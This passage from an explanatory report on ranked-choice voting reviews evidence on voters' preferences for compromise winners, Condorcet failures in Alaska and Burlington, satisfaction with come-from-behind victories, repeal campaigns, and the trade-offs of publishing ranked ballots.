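Ambuehl and Bernheim then looked for the rule that best matched each student's choices in 17 such cases. Many of the rules were point systems that give 1 point for first place, *s* for second and 0 for last. In the example, A gets 2 + 3*s* points and C gets 3, so A wins when *s* is more than 1/3. Borda is the system with *s* = 1/2, and higher values put more weight on avoiding last places.

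More than 60 percent of the students chose as if *s* were above 1/2. Fewer than 5 percent followed the Condorcet rule, or 10.6 percent counting every possible Condorcet method, and about 1 percent followed plurality. The assigned rules fit the choices well, and 42 percent of the students matched theirs in all 17 cases. Samples of the general population in the United States and Sweden gave similar results. A revised version, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (Ambühl and Bernheim, 2024), concludes that most people care more about sparing others their worst outcome than about giving them their best.

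The students' choices also conflicted with the no-spoiler axiom. They generally kept their choice when Ambuehl and Bernheim made an unchosen option unavailable but left it in the rankings, but often changed it when the researchers removed that option from the rankings as well. In the example, removing B leaves a vote of three to two for C over A, with no sign that A was a compromise. Someone who then switches from A to C violates the axiom, but may have a sensible reason.

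These were choices for small groups, with no campaigns or tactical voting, so the students might want a different rule for public elections. Ambuehl and Bernheim found only suggestive evidence that people who favoured compromise in the experiment also preferred to elect compromise candidates.

In Alaska's August 2022 election, both standards favour Begich. He was the Condorcet winner. Of the ballots that ranked two of the three candidates, about 8,300 had him last, compared with more than 60,000 each for Peltola and Sarah Palin. The standards are more likely to conflict when a bare majority's favourite is everyone else's last choice.

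### When the early leader loses

No experiment seems to have tested directly whether people object when a Condorcet winner loses. The closest evidence concerns American presidents who lost the popular vote. In two experiments, Carey, Helmke and colleagues (2021) found that such a loss significantly reduced the winner's perceived legitimacy, and that the size of the deficit made no difference. But a Condorcet failure is harder to see than a popular-vote loss, because it appears only after someone has compared the candidates in pairs. Many Alaskans may have thought of Peltola as the popular-vote winner, because she had the most first choices.

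Voters may instead object to results that satisfy the axiom. Cerrone and McClintock (2023), in *Come-from-behind victories under ranked-choice voting and runoff*, studied elections in which the candidate with the most first choices loses after later rounds. They recruited 3,471 registered voters online in October and November 2020 for a survey experiment based on a 2018 congressional race in Maine, in which a Democrat unseated a Republican in this way. They varied the voting rule and whether the leader lost, or would probably have lost in another round. They combined answers about fairness, legitimacy, transparency and four other qualities into one satisfaction score.

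A come-from-behind victory significantly reduced satisfaction under IRV and had a weaker effect under a runoff held on a separate day. Under plurality, respondents were not troubled by a winner who lacked a majority and would probably have lost a runoff. This complicates the case for IRV, because a candidate who overtakes the leader in the last round has beaten the leader head to head. Such victories are how IRV avoids some of the Condorcet failures that plurality produces.

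A Condorcet method might cause even more dissatisfaction. In Alaska it would have elected Begich, who finished third. Zhang and colleagues, whose simulations favoured Condorcet methods, warn that people can challenge a result's legitimacy when the winner trails in first-place votes early on. So the rule with the fewest Condorcet failures may not be the one whose results people accept most readily.

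Party and familiarity with the voting rule also affected satisfaction. According to the Electoral Reform Research Group's *Insights from Maine and Other States*, a summary of the same experiment, 51 percent of Republicans were dissatisfied with the results under IRV, compared with 42 percent of independents and 37 percent of Democrats. Republicans were also much more opposed to any change in electoral rules. Unfamiliarity with the rule lowered satisfaction most under IRV, but the difference between the rules disappeared among people who knew their rule very well. People may come to like IRV as they learn about it, or people who already like it may learn more about it.

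Voters also seem to hold conflicting views. In the survey experiment in *Ranked Choice Voting is an Acquired Taste*, 78 percent preferred voting for one candidate and 22 percent preferred IRV. Yet 49 percent considered it very or extremely important for the winner to have a majority, which plurality does not require.

### Do explanations and experience build confidence?

Most voters say they understand IRV. New America's *The Voting Experience*, a review of the research, reports that 86 percent of polling-place voters surveyed in San Francisco in 2004 understood it fairly or perfectly well. In New York's 2021 exit polls, 79 percent said they understood it very or extremely well. IRV does somewhat worse than plurality in direct comparisons. In one, 61 percent of voters in IRV cities found the instructions very easy to understand, compared with 73 percent in plurality cities. These surveys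 measure whether people understand the ballot and the count, not whether they know that IRV can eliminate the Condorcet winner.

There is less evidence on whether IRV affects trust in democracy. *Ranked-Choice Voting and Democratic Attitudes* proposed that IRV would increase support for democracy, even among people whose candidate loses. Its survey experiment found some evidence that taking part in an IRV election affects how people see democracy.

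*Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022), a review of research on explaining collective decisions, reports that explanations based on axioms made people more satisfied with results in user studies. One of the methods it describes was for ranked-choice voting. But greater satisfaction doesn't show that people got better at judging results. An explanation that mentions only the axioms a rule satisfies might persuade people even when the rule has violated another one.

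*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compared three kinds of explanation in a laboratory experiment on participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Some participants saw how two voting rules worked, step by step. Others saw how much 200 simulated voters gained from each result, or how each result divided the money among districts and types of project. None of the explanations included how often the rules violate an axiom.

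Barkley (2025), in *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked Choice Voting*, also varied the type of ballot and the instructions among 923 eligible American voters, but did not vary what they knew about the rule's record. No published study appears to have tested whether learning a rule's violation rate changes anyone's trust in it. An experiment could test this by randomly telling people that IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about 1 percent of elections, telling them about its failure to do so in Alaska, or telling them both. It could show whether a low rate reassures people or whether one memorable failure outweighs it.

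### Repeal in Burlington and Alaska

Burlington's voters narrowly repealed IRV in March 2010, a year after Bob Kiss won the mayoral election although Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner. They voted in 2021 to bring it back for city council elections, and in 2023 to extend it to mayoral elections.

Repeal would not have prevented the Condorcet failure. It restored a rule under which the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody reaches 40 percent. On the 2009 ballots, the runoff would have been between Kiss and Kurt Wright, and Montroll would again have been eliminated. Some voters may still have turned against IRV because of the failure. But Wright's supporters objected instead that he had led in first choices and lost. A controversy over the city's telecom company had also hurt Kiss by the time of the repeal vote. The result doesn't show how many voters had each motive.

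Cerrone and McClintock found that the vast majority of American places with a come-from-behind victory in their first or second use of IRV later repealed it or faced a visible attempt to repeal it. Places that use runoffs did not show this pattern. Maine had a come-from-behind victory in 2018, and Republicans there fiercely opposed IRV, but Graham-Squire and McCune found no Condorcet failure there. This suggests that a leader's visible defeat provokes more opposition than an axiom failure, although places that adopted IRV may differ in other ways from places that use runoffs.

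Alaska does not fit this pattern, because Peltola led in first choices throughout the August 2022 count. The state approved its system in 2020, first used it in 2022 and voted on repeal in 2024 and 2026. Stone (2026) reports in *Early results show Alaskans narrowly rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* that the 2026 measure had mainly Republican backing. That measure lost more clearly than the 2024 measure, with 53.52 percent against repeal in the unofficial count of November 13.

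Republicans could have disliked the August 2022 result because a Democrat won or because Begich, the Condorcet winner and a fellow Republican, lost. Either complaint would lead to a vote for repeal. The arguments that Percival reports from the 2026 campaign had little to do with Condorcet winners. Supporters of repeal complained that the system was confusing, that little-known candidates reached the general election and that stronger ones withdrew after the primary. Defenders said that open primaries give voters more choice and that rankings let them support a minor candidate and still have a say between the finalists. The measure would also have repealed rules on disclosing political donations, so the vote was not only about IRV.

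The 2026 measure would have brought back party primaries and plurality voting, but that might not have helped Begich either. If the people who ranked him or Palin first in August 2022 had voted in a Republican primary, Palin would have won by 58,974 votes to 53,810, and Peltola would then have beaten her.

### What campaigners do with the findings

Supporters of reform presented the 2025 study of about 4,000 elections as a clear endorsement. In *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting*, published by Independent Voter News, Cara Brown McCormick wrote that ranked-choice methods did better than plurality on almost every measure of fairness. The article gives no violation rate for any rule, so readers cannot tell how often plurality fails or how much switching to another rule would help.

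The article also uses "ranked choice voting" for both IRV and Condorcet methods, although Americans usually mean IRV. It praises Condorcet methods for avoiding the center squeeze, but does not mention that a center squeeze occurred under IRV in Alaska, which it later lists among the places that have made progress. A reader could easily credit IRV with an advantage of Condorcet methods.

The economist Eric Maskin, whom the article quotes in support of reform, had written in The Washington Post in 2022, with the law professor Edward Foley, that Alaska's system was flawed but had an easy fix. Foley (2023) developed the proposal, called Total Vote Runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round, as Baldwin's method does. Critics can thus use the same failure to argue for counting ranked ballots differently instead of returning to plurality.

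Supporters of IRV answer that much of the criticism relies on simulated voters. *Shaky political “science” misses mark on ranked choice voting* criticizes the simulations by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz for using a survey instead of ballots from nearly a thousand real IRV elections. The objection has some merit, because McCune and colleagues later found that most of the advantage of Condorcet methods in those simulations disappeared when voters left candidates unranked. But ballots cast under IRV don't establish how another rule would perform either. Critics can also point to simulations by Zhang and colleagues, which included incomplete ballots and still ranked IRV near the bottom.

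The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), which neither endorses nor opposes IRV, considers sweeping national claims about it dubious because so few states and cities use it. That caution applies to supporters and opponents alike, since the American record is short and comes mostly from a few cities.

### When anyone can check the ballots

Published ballots let losing candidates and their supporters check a result themselves. In Oakland, outside groups that support IRV found the counting error by examining the county's ballot records, and the rightful winner eventually took office. The discovery gave people a reason to doubt the original count, but it also showed that outsiders could catch a mistake officials had missed.

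Publication can also make a rule look worse than one whose failures remain hidden. People blame IRV for electing Peltola in August 2022 partly because its ranked ballots show that Begich would have beaten her head-to-head. Plurality would also have elected her on those ballots, but if Alaskans had marked only one candidate, nobody could have used the ballots to show that Begich would have won that matchup.

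Critics can also search the ballots for any failure that suits them. In more than half of the 182 elections that Graham-Squire and McCune examined, the winner had less than half of all ballots cast, so a critic who tries enough standards will often find one that the result violates. Defenders can be just as selective, since the Condorcet winner in Oakland's corrected results can be Manigo, Resnick or nobody, depending on how one treats unranked candidates. Election officials could limit this by announcing before the vote which axioms they will check and how they will treat unranked candidates.

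Publishing full rankings can also endanger ballot secrecy. A vote buyer could ask for an unusual order of minor candidates and then look for it in the published file. Some electronic voting systems try to let voters check the count without being able to prove to a buyer how they voted. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) tested an application of this kind, in which people could take a buyer's money and secretly vote as they wished. 34 participants said they felt confident or focused during the study, while 19 found it overwhelming and complained that they did not understand it or that the tasks were too complex. One participant understood the protection but disliked having to lie to use it.
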